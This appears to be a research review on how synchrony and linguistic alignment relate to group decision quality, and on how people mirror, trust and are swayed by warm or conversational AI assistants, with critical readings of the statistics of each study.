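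Even the link with cohesion depends on which signal researchers measure. Gordon and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which groups of three built origami boats. Groups whose smiles were synchronised felt more cohesive. Groups whose skin conductance (a sign of arousal) was synchronised were tenser and in a worse mood, so people can be in step because they are all anxious about the same thing.

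Gonzales and colleagues gave 324 students, in groups of four to six, 20 minutes to answer 22 questions from almanacs, either face to face or by text chat. In groups whose members matched each other's function words more closely, members liked each other more, whichever way they communicated. Face-to-face groups that matched more also got more answers right, by 0.58 standard deviations for each standard deviation of matching. In chat groups, the relation was slightly negative and could easily have been chance.

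Gonzales and colleagues suggest that switching between the almanac and the keyboard may have kept chat groups from matching in a way that helped them. Even if so, members of chat groups that matched more still tended to like each other more. Using matching to pick the best chat groups would therefore have identified those that got on well, but not those that had the right answers. This matters for AI assistants because many people use them by typing.

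### When ease gets in the way

The clearest example of groups misjudging their own performance comes from an experiment by Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale. They gave a problem to groups whose members belonged to the same fraternity or sorority, and added a newcomer about five minutes into the discussion. Kellogg School of Management's *Embracing the ‘socially distinct’ outsider* (2009) reports that groups joined by someone from their own house thought they had worked well together, but groups joined by someone from a rival house did significantly better at solving the problem, despite feeling less effective.

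The improvement seems to have come from the existing members. The outsiders did not bring better ideas or ask harder questions. A member who agreed with the outsider risked seeming disloyal, so he took care to justify his view on its merits, and the others worked harder to resolve an uncomfortable situation. Nobody measured synchrony, so the experiment doesn't show that being out of step helps. It does show that the same change can make a group feel worse about its work and do it better, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use felt rapport as a sign of quality.

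Gelfand, Caluori and colleagues (2020), in *The cultural evolutionary trade-off of ritualistic synchrony*, had 80 groups of three or four people chant one-syllable words for six minutes, with members chanting either the same words as each other or different ones. The groups then chose between companies. One randomly chosen member of each group had more complete information than the rest, and shared it in 44.7% of the groups that had chanted the same words, compared with 78.6% of those that had chanted different words. Every informed member in the different-word groups argued at least once for the option they favoured. Only 78.9% did so in the same-word groups, and those who did argue for it repeated their arguments less often.

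These outcomes are about speaking up. A group might still choose well if its informed member stays quiet, but this is unlikely to happen often when the others lack the facts. In a separate experiment with 42 groups, Gelfand and colleagues found that people who had walked in step wrote less creative stories together than people who had walked at their own pace, although the stories were no shorter or simpler. *Joint Action Enhances Cohesion and Positive Affect, but Suppresses Aspects of Creativity* also reports this combination of more cohesion and less creativity when people shared a goal.

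Being in step with someone in authority can also make people more willing to do harm when that person tells them to. Medical Xpress (2012) describes two experiments by Scott Wiltermuth in which participants walked with an experimenter, either in step, out of step or with no instruction about their steps. In the first, with 70 people, those who walked in step felt closer to the experimenter. In the second, with 89 people, the experimenter then told participants to kill live bugs by putting as many as they could into a funnel. Scientific American's *Acting in Unison Stirs Up Aggression* reports that those who had walked in step were more destructive.

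Wiltermuth's result fits the earlier case of people who become readier to accept advice of any kind, although killing bugs is not a decision with a right answer. Wiltermuth did not test whether walking in step also made people readier to follow good instructions. The same walking exercise has made people more cooperative in other experiments, as Gelfand and colleagues point out, so synchrony is not simply harmful.

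Whether synchrony helps also depends on the task. *Resonance as a Design Strategy for AI and Social Robots* describes an experiment by Wood and colleagues in which groups did a synchronisation exercise and then a complicated verbal coordination task. They performed worse than other groups, reported more conflict and felt less cohesive, even though synchrony usually comes with good feeling. Gelfand and colleagues likewise note in their review that synchrony may not help when group members have different, specialised roles.

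Disagreement can also lower synchrony. Stevanovic and Himberg (2021), in *Movement synchrony*, cite a study by Paxton and Dale in which pairs moved less in step while arguing than during friendly conversation. A group having a useful argument over a hidden fact could therefore look badly synchronised, and an evaluator who averaged synchrony over the whole discussion would mark the group down for it.

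### Matching the words that matter

A Danish experiment suggests that what people align on matters more than how much they align. Sixteen pairs did a visual task in which each person saw two brief displays and said which contained a slightly darker patch. They first answered separately. If they disagreed, they talked it over for as long as they liked and gave a joint answer. The researchers compared each pair's sensitivity to contrast with that of its better member.

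In *Coming to Terms* (2012), Fusaroli, Bahrami and colleagues report that most people readily adapted to their partner's language, but that alignment in general did not improve the pair's performance. Aligning on vocabulary that was useful for the task, however, correlated strongly with better performance. Fusaroli and Tylén explain that if, for example, one person says "I am almost sure" and the other says "I think", it is hard to tell who is more confident. Once both use the same expressions, they can compare their confidence and go with whoever saw more.

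Fusaroli and Tylén later reanalysed the same conversations and found that the best pairs developed routines that both speakers shared. Early on, the partners repeated each other at length ("I saw nothing", "I didn't see anything either"). Later, one would name a corner of the screen and the other would agree, so they reached an answer in a few words. Either person could take either part, and the successful pairs varied the routine as the task became easier or harder. Measures of these shared routines predicted performance better than measures of how much the partners repeated each other, and adding the repetition measures did not improve the prediction.

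### How firm is this evidence?

Counting positive and negative results would be misleading because the studies measured such different things. Only some measured whether people got something right.

| Study | Groups analysed | What was in step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kellogg Insight (flight crews) | 38 pairings | Self-reported coordination | Instructor's score |
| Sharika and colleagues | 44 groups | Heart rates | Right or wrong choice |
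| Gonzales and colleagues | About 70 groups | Function words | Right answers; liking |
| Fusaroli and Tylén | 16 pairs | Words, pitch and pauses | Accuracy against the better member |
| Gordon and colleagues | 47 groups | Heartbeats and drumming | Cohesion; later drumming |
| Tomashin and colleagues | 87 groups | Heartbeats | Cohesion |
| Gelfand and colleagues | 80 and 42 groups | Imposed chanting or walking | Speaking up; creativity |

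The samples are small because each group counts as one result. Sharika and colleagues needed more than 200 people to get 44 results, after excluding 12 groups for faulty heart-rate signals and two for very short discussions. They call for a replication with a larger sample.

The researchers also had many choices about how to analyse their data. Calculating synchrony from heart rates requires choosing a threshold, a delay and a window length, each of which can change the result. Sharika and colleagues deserve credit for repeating their analysis with a second kind of program, which gave similar results. Fusaroli and Tylén's final analysis is harder to trust. They used a step-by-step procedure to select from 18 candidate measures with data from only 16 pairs, and the three selected measures together accounted for 92% of the differences in performance. With more candidates than pairs, this kind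 of procedure can find a combination that seems to explain performance well just by chance, so I would expect a much lower figure in a new sample.

The 2012 analysis of the Danish conversations found no benefit from general alignment. In the 2015 analysis, partners who reused each other's words in longer and more varied stretches performed better, although the shared routines predicted performance more strongly. Both analyses used the same 16 pairs, so the difference must come from what the researchers counted as alignment. Someone who had read only one of the papers could misjudge how settled the question was.

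Gelfand and colleagues cite several meta-analyses which found that synchrony can increase cohesion and cooperation, though not every experiment has found this. Findings about decisions have been replicated much less. The second Danish paper reuses the first one's data, and about half of Tomashin and colleagues' groups come from the drumming study. None of the studies in the table repeats the heart-rate prediction or the chanting experiment with new groups. The experiments that imposed synchrony can show cause and effect, but the positive findings about decisions are all correlations, so good decisions may have brought people into step as much as the other way round.

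### What the helpful kind looks like

When coordination accompanied better results, it seems to have helped people share information that one of them lacked. The well-coordinated pilots made more observations and suggestions, and the Danish pairs found a common way to say how sure they were. Chanting the same words doesn't help a group compare companies, and it seems to have made the one person who knew more less inclined to say so. This suggests that measures of synchrony or alignment should be tied to the task. For example, two friends checking a lease might both talk fast, laugh at the same things and use the same number of pronouns, but it would be more informative to know whether they use the same words to describe how carefully each has read the notice clause.

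Even that kind of alignment helps only if confidence is a good guide to who is right. If the more confident friend has misread the clause, a shared vocabulary will only make the two of them agree on the wrong date sooner.

The design of the Danish task may also have protected its pairs. Both people committed to an answer before they spoke, and they talked only when their answers differed, so getting on well could not hide the disagreement. In the chanting experiment, the informed member could stay silent. Being in step may be safe, and sometimes useful, once everyone has stated their own view, but risky before that. None of these studies tested this directly. A researcher could have groups chant together, then ask the members of half the groups to write down their individual choices and reasons before the discussion. If the idea is right, chanting should suppress the informed member's knowledge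 much less in the groups that wrote first.

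## What does it show when a person falls into step with an AI?

Most of the signals that researchers record in human groups, such as heart rate, have no counterpart in a chatbot. Only language, timing and action can align. In a chat window, the pause before a reply depends largely on the model's speed and the length of the answer, so smooth turn-taking is poor evidence that the partners are paying attention to each other. Actions can align only when the person and the machine do something together, such as steering a vehicle. For most people who use an assistant, language is therefore the only useful signal.

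A language model can easily match a user's words because it composes each reply from the conversation so far, including everything the user has typed. Developers can strengthen this tendency through training or by instructing the model to copy the user's style. Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Like Us, Hunty* that models increasingly adapt to the way their users write. A high alignment score may therefore reflect how the model was set up rather than how well it and the user get on. The assistant that reused the tenant's phrases may have done the same with everyone else it talked to that day.

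The usual style-matching score does not show who adapted to whom. Suppose pronouns make up 6% of the tenant's words and 10% of the assistant's, which gives a score of 0.75. The score rises to 1 whether the assistant drops to 6% or the tenant rises to 10%, but in the first case the tenant has not adapted to the assistant.

### Who moves toward whom

To separate the two directions, a researcher has to use the order of the turns:

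1. Compare each of the person's turns with the AI's turn just before it. This measures how far the person follows the AI.
2. Compare each of the AI's turns with the person's turn just before it. This measures how far the AI follows the person.
3. Compare each turn with the same speaker's previous one, because someone who keeps using a word may not be taking it from the partner.
4. Repeat the first two comparisons with turns from other conversations about the same task, and subtract the result. Anyone discussing a lease will say "notice period", whoever said it first.

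Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues (2025), in *Human Alignment*, made the first and third comparisons in a simple word game. In each round, two players each write a word without seeing the other's, then reveal both. They continue until they write the same word, for up to 16 rounds. Twenty people in the UK played 16 games each, some with another person and some with the language model GPT-4o. The researchers also varied what they told players about their partner, so some people who thought they were playing with an AI were playing with a person, and vice versa.

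Pairs of people matched on a word after 6.4 rounds on average, while people paired with the model took 8.4. The share of games that ended in a match did not differ reliably (78% and 72%). To see who was following whom, Cazalets and colleagues used a database of word associations to score how closely each word related to the player's own last word and to the partner's. People's words were less closely related to the partner's last word when the partner was the model. Players' beliefs about the partner made no detectable difference, so players seem to have reacted to how it played.

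Cazalets and colleagues suggest that players noticed the model moving toward their words more than a person would, and so stayed where they were and let it come to them. One game, which the paper prints in full, shows why this would be sensible.

| Round | Person | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | sunshine | cellar |
| 2 | stairs | rays |
| 3 | step | basement |
| 4 | dark | ladder |
| 5 | loft | shadow |
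| 6 | hatch | attic |
| 7 | door | door |

In round 2, the person moved from "sunshine" to something near "cellar" while the model moved from "cellar" to something near "sunshine", so they missed each other. The same thing seems to have happened in rounds 4 and 5, where each player responded to the other's last word. They would have scored high on a measure of how closely each followed the other. When a partner always follows, staying put works better, so a person's low alignment score can be a sign of good coordination.

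This explanation is plausible but unproven. The model may have a different vocabulary from British adults, which would also slow the game down. The same 20 people played all the games, so the 228 games in the analysis provide much less independent evidence than 228 games played by different people would.

### Taking up an AI's words without trusting it

Another way to establish the direction of influence is to control what the AI says and see whether people's language changes. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) reports two experiments that did this. In the first, 97 people used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. Hidden instructions made its suggestions warm and empathetic for half of them and formal for the rest. Each participant then talked for about five minutes with an interviewer who did not know which version they had used.

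The researchers counted how many of the chatbot's words appeared in each utterance by a participant. They then repeated the count using the words that the other version had shown to a randomly chosen participant. Both versions dealt with the same complaints, so the second count shows how much overlap the task would produce anyway. The average was 3.00 words per utterance for the words participants had seen and 2.79 for the words from the other version. The chatbot's style therefore accounted for about 0.2 of the 3 shared words.

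The effect is small but informative, because it appeared after participants had finished with the chatbot and were talking to someone else. By then, they were no longer trying to make themselves understood to a machine.

In the second experiment, 20 teams of three or four people had 40 minutes to work out which arrangements of gems put a curse on a treasure chest. A voice assistant called the "Puzzle Master" interrupted at fixed times with useful or useless hints, in either a human or a robotic voice. Its messages were all recordings, so it could not adapt to the teams, and any alignment had to come from the people.

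For each object in the puzzle, the researchers tracked how often a team used the assistant's term instead of another. For example, a team might say "diamonds" until the assistant said "gems". To remove the effect of a general drift toward shared vocabulary, the researchers compared the change for objects the assistant had just mentioned with the change for objects it had not. Their estimates for the main terms are as follows.

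| Change in use of the assistant's terms | Useful hints | Useless hints |
|---|---|---|
| Human voice | +15 points | +11 points |
| Robotic voice | +6 points | −1 point |

Participants generally did not trust the assistant, least of all when its hints were useless, and 77% did not consider it a teammate. Riedl and colleagues conclude that teams could resist an unhelpful assistant's terms for the main parts of the puzzle but still picked up its terms for minor parts. The estimates support the claim about the main parts only for the robotic voice. When the voice was human, teams that heard useless hints adopted the assistant's terms for those parts almost as much as teams that heard useful hints.

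The assistant influenced the topics teams discussed as well as their vocabulary. Teams talked more about whatever it had just mentioned, even though half of them were hearing useless hints. If an AI can draw people's attention to one topic, it can also draw it away from another, which can lead to errors of omission.

Teams that adopted more of the assistant's terms did not feel closer as a team, either. The teams that heard useless hints in a robotic voice adopted the fewest terms but were the most cohesive, judging by how often they said words like "we". Riedl and colleagues suggest that such a voice was easy to treat as an outsider. This is tentative because there were only five teams in each condition, but it is a reason to measure people's alignment with the AI separately from their alignment with each other.

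Low trust may even increase mirroring. In *Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025), 42 people played a resource allocation game with an AI and a human teammate. The human teammate, who worked for the researchers, expressed high, neutral or low trust. Lower trust went with more mirroring words, which the paper interprets as a response to uncertainty. This would make sense if people stay close to a partner's wording when they doubt it has understood them, much as they repeat an address back over a bad phone line.

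This is a three-page conference paper with a small sample, so the result needs to be replicated. If it is, measuring rapport by mirroring would sometimes give the highest scores to the people who trusted their partner least.

### An AI in the team can change how the people work together

When several people work with an AI, researchers can still compare the people's bodily signals with each other. Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, had teams of three fly a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. One member steered left and right, another steered up and down, and the third controlled the speed. In ten teams, all three were ordinary participants. In the other 12, the third member was "Alice", introduced as an advanced AI but really an experimenter who knew the task well and spoke through a voice changer.

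The all-human teams got through more rings. The difference was negligible for the largest rings and clear for the smaller ones, which required more precise coordination. People who flew with Alice pressed their controls more often and talked less. Their pupils were wider, a sign of arousal, and they blinked more, which the researchers interpret as lower engagement or a heavier mental load.

Qin and colleagues also measured synchrony between the brain activity of the two participants who steered. In the theta band (4 to 8 cycles per second), synchrony was higher in the teams with Alice, which did worse. In the faster alpha and beta bands, it was slightly lower in those teams, but these differences could easily have been chance. They still discuss reduced alpha and beta synchrony as an effect of adding the AI, which their tests do not support. Within the all-human teams, higher alpha and beta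 synchrony was associated with better flying.

The theta result is a warning that two people's brains may synchronise because both people are struggling with the same awkward AI teammate. An evaluator who saw only the increased synchrony might conclude that the AI had brought them together.

It is harder to say that believing Alice was an AI caused the worse performance. The all-human teams took part in an earlier phase of the study, with different people. Alice also used a keyboard and an ordinary screen, while everyone else wore a headset. The experimenter playing Alice had to behave consistently with every team, which may have made Alice less responsive than a normal teammate. A stronger test would have the same experimenter fly the same way with every team and tell only half of them that Alice was an AI.

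Participants came to trust Alice, the supposed AI, more over three sessions, and by the last one they rated her about as helpful as other teams rated their human teammate. But their teams still did not catch up with the others in performance. The gap was not statistically reliable in the first session but was clear in the third.

### When the AI does the matching

In the studies so far, either people aligned with their partner or the researchers did not control the partner's behaviour. Basoah and colleagues instead tested what happens when a developer makes the AI speak like the user. They studied sociolects, which are ways of speaking associated with a social group. Their participants were 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang, which is used mainly by LGBTQ+ people in the United States.

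Each participant watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. Before each answer, they could accept a suggestion from an AI or work it out themselves. For one video the suggestions were in standard American English, and for the other they were in the participant's sociolect. The researchers had generated the suggestions in advance and had other speakers of the sociolect check that the sociolect versions sounded right. Reliance was the share of suggestions that a participant accepted.

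The researchers expected people to rely more on an AI that spoke like them. Speakers of African American English relied on it slightly less than on one that used standard English, by 0.12 standard deviations, and also trusted it less and found it more frustrating. For speakers of Queer slang, the difference in reliance was 0.08 standard deviations in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The paper's abstract nevertheless says that both groups relied more on the AI that used standard English.

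Participants' comments help explain this. Some enjoyed the familiar style, and one was pleased to be called "diva". Others found it forced or thought it mocked their community. A person who adopts someone else's dialect can cause the same offence, so in this respect participants may have judged the AI much as they would a stranger.

The correlation between felt connection and reliance can also mislead. In the Queer slang group, participants felt more "social presence", or connection, with the AI that used their slang, by 0.23 standard deviations, but the slang did not increase their reliance on it. Yet those who felt more connected to that AI tended to accept more of its suggestions. Perhaps people who were already inclined to accept the suggestions also felt more connected. Participants also found the slang more frustrating, which could have cancelled out any effect of connection on reliance.

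The AI in this experiment imitated a group's way of speaking with stock phrases and did not learn from what each participant wrote. An assistant that picked up the tenant's own expressions might have a different effect, because she might not notice the mirroring and so could not resent it. Basoah and colleagues' measure of reliance did not separate right suggestions from wrong ones, so the small drop in reliance could have made people's answers better or worse.

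An assistant can also adapt its examples to the user. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for a fictional flood barrier, then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. The assistant made the same arguments to everyone, but for half the participants it explained them with analogies from their own work, studies or hobbies. Among people who first approved the budget and then spoke to an assistant with a neutral tone, 54% changed their minds when it used these analogies and 60% when it did not, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

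Yazan and colleagues contrast such changes of presentation with changes of content. They cite an experiment in which explanations based on the user's own criteria for the decision made people agree with an AI more often in two of three tasks. If an assistant explains notice periods to the tenant in terms of football, it matches her interests but gives her no better reason to accept its advice. She does have a better reason if it responds to her problem by checking the clause with her main concern in mind, which is to avoid paying double rent. The advice could still be wrong in either case.

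### Perspective-taking is a different skill from mirroring

A person can also adapt to an AI by giving it information it lacks, without sounding any more like it. Suppose the tenant's landlord had changed the notice clause in a separate letter. If the tenant considers what information the assistant has, she will realise that the letter is missing and paste it in. Psychologists call the ability to work out what someone else knows, believes or wants "theory of mind". Using it may make her messages less like the assistant's, because she is supplying what its replies lack.

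Riedl and Weidmann tested whether some of their 667 participants were better than others at working with an AI, over and above being good at the questions. Participants worked first alone and then with an AI. Average scores cannot show this ability because people faced different questions, some harder than others. Riedl and Weidmann therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions together.

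Their main model has one equation for each situation:

chance of a right answer alone = logit⁻¹(θ − β)

chance of a right answer with the AI = logit⁻¹(κ − (β + γ))

Here θ is a person's ability working alone and κ is their ability working with the AI. β is how hard the question is for people working alone, and γ is how much harder or easier it becomes with the AI. The function logit⁻¹ turns the result into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 73% and −1 becomes 27%. For example, someone with a θ of 0 has a 27% chance on a question with a β of 1. If that person's κ is 1 and the question's γ is −0.5, their chance with the AI is logit⁻¹(0.5), or 62%.

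A statistical model that gave each person two abilities, one for answering alone and one for answering with an AI, was better at predicting answers it had not been fitted to than a model with a single ability. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, but most participants answered only three questions alone, too few to measure their solo ability well. Among those who answered six alone, the correlation was 0.64. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, so being good at the questions matters more for working with an AI than a correlation of 0.34 would imply, though working with an AI may still involve a separate skill.

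That skill could just be a readiness to accept what the AI says, which would raise scores whenever the AI is right. Riedl and Weidmann checked this by estimating κ separately for questions the AI could and could not solve by itself. People who simply deferred should have done well on the first set and badly on the second, but the two estimates correlated at 0.80. Some of this may reflect ordinary knowledge of the subject, which helps on both sets, but the correlation is still good evidence that deference isn't the whole explanation.

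In 2025, Riedl and Weidmann estimated the average gains at 29 percentage points with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama-3.1-8B. The November 2026 version of the study lowers the estimates to 24 and 16, and no longer finds a clear difference between the two models.

### How they scored theory of mind

Riedl and Weidmann used a language model, GPT-4.1, rather than a psychological test to rate how far a person's messages to the AI showed signs that the person was thinking about the AI's knowledge and abilities, and writing with them in mind. GPT-4.1 rated the messages about each question separately, using everything the person had typed but not the AI's replies. Riedl and Weidmann then averaged each person's ratings.

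People scored 120 of the conversations as a check on the language models' ratings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of a single human rater was only 0.13, while the combined ratings from several models reached 0.90. The models' ratings agreed moderately with the human ones, at 0.42. The models were evidently detecting something consistent, but it may not have been perspective-taking, since people could hardly agree on whether a message showed it and similar models may make the same mistakes.

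People with higher theory-of-mind scores did better with the AI. The link between the score and right answers was 0.40 on the model's scale when people worked alone (uncertainty range −0.16 to 0.99), and it was stronger by 0.65 when they worked with the AI (0.02 to 1.26). Riedl and Weidmann describe this as theory of mind predicting performance with the AI but not alone. The claim about solo work is too strong, because the range for solo work includes a fairly large positive effect. The data do support, though narrowly, the claim that the score mattered more when people worked with the AI.

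The score also explains only a little of why some people work better with an AI than others. It had a correlation of 0.22 with the part of collaborative ability unrelated to solo ability, so it explains about 5% of the differences between people in that part.

### Did perspective-taking cause the better results?

Riedl and Weidmann say that their study cannot establish this. Nobody assigned participants to take the AI's perspective, and people who did so may have differed in other ways, such as how much they had used chatbots before.

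The researchers' best evidence comes from comparing people with themselves. When someone's messages showed more perspective-taking than usual for that person, the AI's replies also tended to be better. Lasting differences between people, such as education or experience with chatbots, cannot explain this. The result also held after the researchers controlled for the question, message length, spelling and writing complexity.

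However, a clear and complete message should get a better reply whatever its writer was thinking. Someone might include all the relevant facts out of habit, and GPT-4.1 could still rate the message as a sign of theory of mind. Language models also rated the replies' quality, so a shared bias toward a certain kind of conversation could have strengthened the link.

An experiment could settle much of this. Before each message, a random half of users would note what the AI cannot know about the problem, while the other half spent the same time writing a different note. If the first group's answers improved more, perspective-taking would more likely be the cause.

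The kind of task probably matters too. In this study, the AI's replies were worse when people rewrote the question more heavily or took more turns to discuss it. This is unsurprising on a multiple-choice test, where pasting in the whole question gives the AI everything it needs. The tenant's case is different, because the assistant can't take the landlord's letter into account unless she mentions it.

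## Does a warm manner make people accept wrong answers?

Suppose tenants with the same lease each ask one of two assistants the same question about the notice period. Both assistants wrongly answer "one month", but one replies plainly while the other first praises the question and then adds a smiling emoji. If tenants with the cheerful assistant acted on the wrong answer more often, its manner must have been the cause, because nothing else differed.

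Experiments on warmth therefore need to keep the advice fixed. Telling a model to be friendlier may change its advice too, because models trained to sound warmer can also become less accurate, as the next section discusses. It is safer to write the advice first and then change only its tone.

### One set of answers in two tones

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions and a chatbot to help. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, randomly assigned to the questions.

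The researchers also randomly assigned each participant a warm or a neutral chatbot throughout. They generated the neutral answers first and had the warm chatbot rewrite them. Every warm answer began with "Amazing question!", included emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants saw the chatbot's answer automatically and had to wait ten seconds before moving on. They could also ask it more questions, search the web or consult another AI, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

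Participants noticed the change of tone, but they did not find the neutral chatbot cold. On a seven-point scale, they rated the warm answers 5.66 for warmth and the neutral ones 4.78, which is still above the midpoint.

The table shows the main estimates in log-odds, the scale of Riedl and Weidmann's model (0 is a 50% chance). The trust estimates are for a person one standard deviation more trusting than average.

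| Effect on | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, from warmth | 0.66 (p = 0.057) | 0.72 (p = 0.030) | 0.47 (p = 0.077) |
| Accuracy, from warmth | 0.66 (p = 0.057) | −0.29 (p = 0.347) | 0.18 (p = 0.225) |
| Agreement, from trust | 0.54 (p = 0.005) | 0.71 (p < 0.001) | 0.51 (p < 0.001) |
| Accuracy, from trust | 0.54 (p = 0.005) | −0.37 (p = 0.028) | 0.06 (p = 0.453) |

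An effect of 0.72 would raise someone's chance of agreeing with a wrong answer from 50% to 67%. Many participants were already very likely or very unlikely to agree, so the tone changed their chances less. The average rise for the whole sample was about ten percentage points, based on a rough calculation from the published estimates.

### A general rise in agreement

Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth had a significant effect only when the chatbot was wrong. They suggest that a friendly tone nudges people to agree when conflicting sources have left them uncertain. But the p-values were 0.030 when the chatbot was wrong and 0.057 when it was right, just either side of the usual 0.05 threshold, which applies to each estimate separately. Showing that warmth had a larger effect when the chatbot was wrong requires a test of the difference between the two effects, and the paper reports none.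 The difference is only 0.06. If we treat the two estimates as independent, its uncertainty range runs from about −0.9 to 1.0, so there is no good reason to think that the effects differ.

Warmth increased agreement with right and wrong answers by similar amounts. If it had made people worse at telling the two apart, they should have agreed more with the wrong answers but no more, or even less, with the right ones. For example, if people with the neutral chatbot accepted 70% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones, adding the two warmth effects would raise these figures to 82% and 63%. Discrimination (d′) would fall only slightly, from 0.65 to 0.59, while the criterion (c) would fall from −0.20 to −0.62, meaning that people would accept any answer more readily.

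This is the most natural reading of the results, but they don't prove it. The range for wrong answers is too wide to support a confident claim, and it is also consistent with a moderate loss of discrimination between right and wrong answers. Even the general rise is uncertain, since the estimate for all answers together was not significant.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows the same pattern, although it did not vary warmth. With a richer interface, the share of right advice that people followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, and the share of wrong advice they followed rose from 56.2% to 64.6%.

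Warmth raised agreement with wrong answers without a detectable loss of accuracy. One reason is that each question had four options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one. The accuracy estimate is also imprecise. It suggests that warmth reduced accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, but the data are compatible with a sizeable loss, no effect or a small gain.

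Across all six questions, the estimated effect of a warm manner on accuracy is slightly positive. That result depends on the researchers having made half of the chatbot's answers wrong. By the earlier derivation, the same rise in acceptance would improve accuracy more if the chatbot were mostly right, as it would be in everyday use.

The study's estimates are less certain because its statistical models hold constant factors that the tone itself could have changed, including participants' trust in chatbots and how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. If warmth worked partly by raising trust, adjusting for trust would remove some of its effect. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups directly would avoid this problem.

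One question, about when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, also had a debatable answer. The researchers counted 2009 (France) as right and 2000 (Estonia) as wrong, but they acknowledge that the answer depends on how one reads the wording. Someone who agreed with the chatbot on this question may have had good reason to.

### What people checked, and whom they trusted

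Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people messaged the chatbot, opened another AI source or opened an ordinary web page. These estimates are also very uncertain, because most people seem to have arrived with fixed checking habits. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened an ordinary web page for all six questions and 63 never opened one.

Checking did not reliably protect people either. Opening more ordinary web pages did not predict accuracy. People who consulted more AI sources were more accurate overall, but a given person did no better on questions where they consulted more than usual. This suggests that some other difference between people, rather than the extra sources, explains the better results.

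After the task, the researchers asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. Only seven mentioned its warmth, four of them as a drawback. One complained that it was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth influences people without their noticing it. This goes too far, because participants noticed the tone when asked to rate it. They may not have known that it influenced them, or it may not have influenced most of them.

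People who trusted chatbots more gave more correct answers when the chatbot was right and fewer when it was wrong. Because half the chatbot's answers were wrong, the two effects almost cancelled out, which makes the overall average misleading.

If a person of average trust has a 50% chance of answering correctly whether the chatbot is right or wrong, then by the study's estimates, someone one standard deviation more trusting has a 63% chance when it is right and a 41% chance when it is wrong. If the chatbot is right half the time, the more trusting person gets 52% of the answers correct. If it is right nine times in ten, they get 61%. Trust would appear to add 2 percentage points in the first case and 11 in the second, although the more trusting person is equally uncritical in both.

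The researchers treat trust as an attitude that people brought to the experiment, but they measured it after the sixth question. Participants rated AI chatbots in general, for example on whether they are reliable and dependable. Someone who had just caught three errors might well have given lower ratings than they would have beforehand. Low trust could therefore be a result of spotting wrong answers as well as a reason for spotting them.

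### A cheerful assistant that persuaded people less

Yazan and colleagues also varied warmth in the flood-barrier study described earlier, in which an assistant gave everyone the same arguments against a budget that experts had recommended. The warm versions opened with praise such as "Great question" and used emojis. Before and after the conversation, participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. The researchers measured persuasion by how much that confidence fell.

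| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Share of initial approvers who changed their minds |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no personal analogies | 11.5 points | 60.3% |
| Warm, no personal analogies | 4.0 points | 57.5% |
| Neutral, personal analogies | 4.4 points | 54.2% |
| Warm, personal analogies | 8.2 points | 56.4% |

Without the analogies, warmth made the assistant less persuasive, by 7.7 points after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. With the analogies, the warm assistant was somewhat more persuasive than the neutral one, though this could have been chance. Averaged over both cases, warmth made almost no difference. Because warmth reduced persuasion only when the analogies were absent, it would be wrong to say that friendliness generally weakens an AI's arguments.

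Warmth did not detectably change people's decisions. With the versions with and without analogies combined, 57% of initial approvers changed their minds after talking to a neutral assistant, the same share as after talking to a warm one. The difference is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way, a range that just includes the ten-point rise in agreement estimated from the question-answering study. The two studies' findings on behaviour may therefore be compatible, even though only one found an effect.

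More importantly, the flood-barrier decision had no right answer. The researchers invented the city, the project and both sets of opinions, and deliberately made neither side correct. A participant who changed their mind was relying on the assistant, but we can't tell whether that was overreliance or good judgment. The study can therefore show whether warmth makes people more willing to follow an AI's advice, but not whether it makes them more willing to follow wrong advice.

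People who trusted the assistant's competence more lost more confidence in the experts, while people with more emotional trust lost less (standardised effects of 0.196 and −0.200). But each effect holds the other kind of trust constant, and the two correlated at about 0.77, so people high in one were usually high in the other. For someone equally high in both, the effects almost cancel out. The balance between the two seems to have mattered, perhaps because people who felt comfortable with the assistant but didn't think highly of its competence had little reason to be persuaded.

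Only trust in competence predicted people's final decisions. The warm tone did not detectably raise either kind of trust. Because the researchers again measured trust after the decision, participants who had followed the assistant's advice may have rated the assistant more highly to justify their choice.

### Chatty answers about health

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested a related feature, conversational style. All 477 participants were told they were helping to test a new health assistant, which then gave them false information, including the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants who saw a more conversational version found the information more credible than those who saw a less conversational one.

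The researchers attribute this to the "negative machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgment. The conversational style seemed to make people apply this rule less. In an earlier conference abstract, which also reports on 477 participants, Liao and Sundar instead attributed the effect to a stronger sense of social presence created by the style. Both could be true, but because the explanation changed, the mechanism seems less certain than the main result.

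Because all the answers were false, this experiment cannot show whether the chatty assistant made people worse at telling true health claims from false ones or would have made both more credible by the same amount. The participants also only judged credibility and did not have to choose a treatment. A person can find a claim more credible without believing it enough to act on it.

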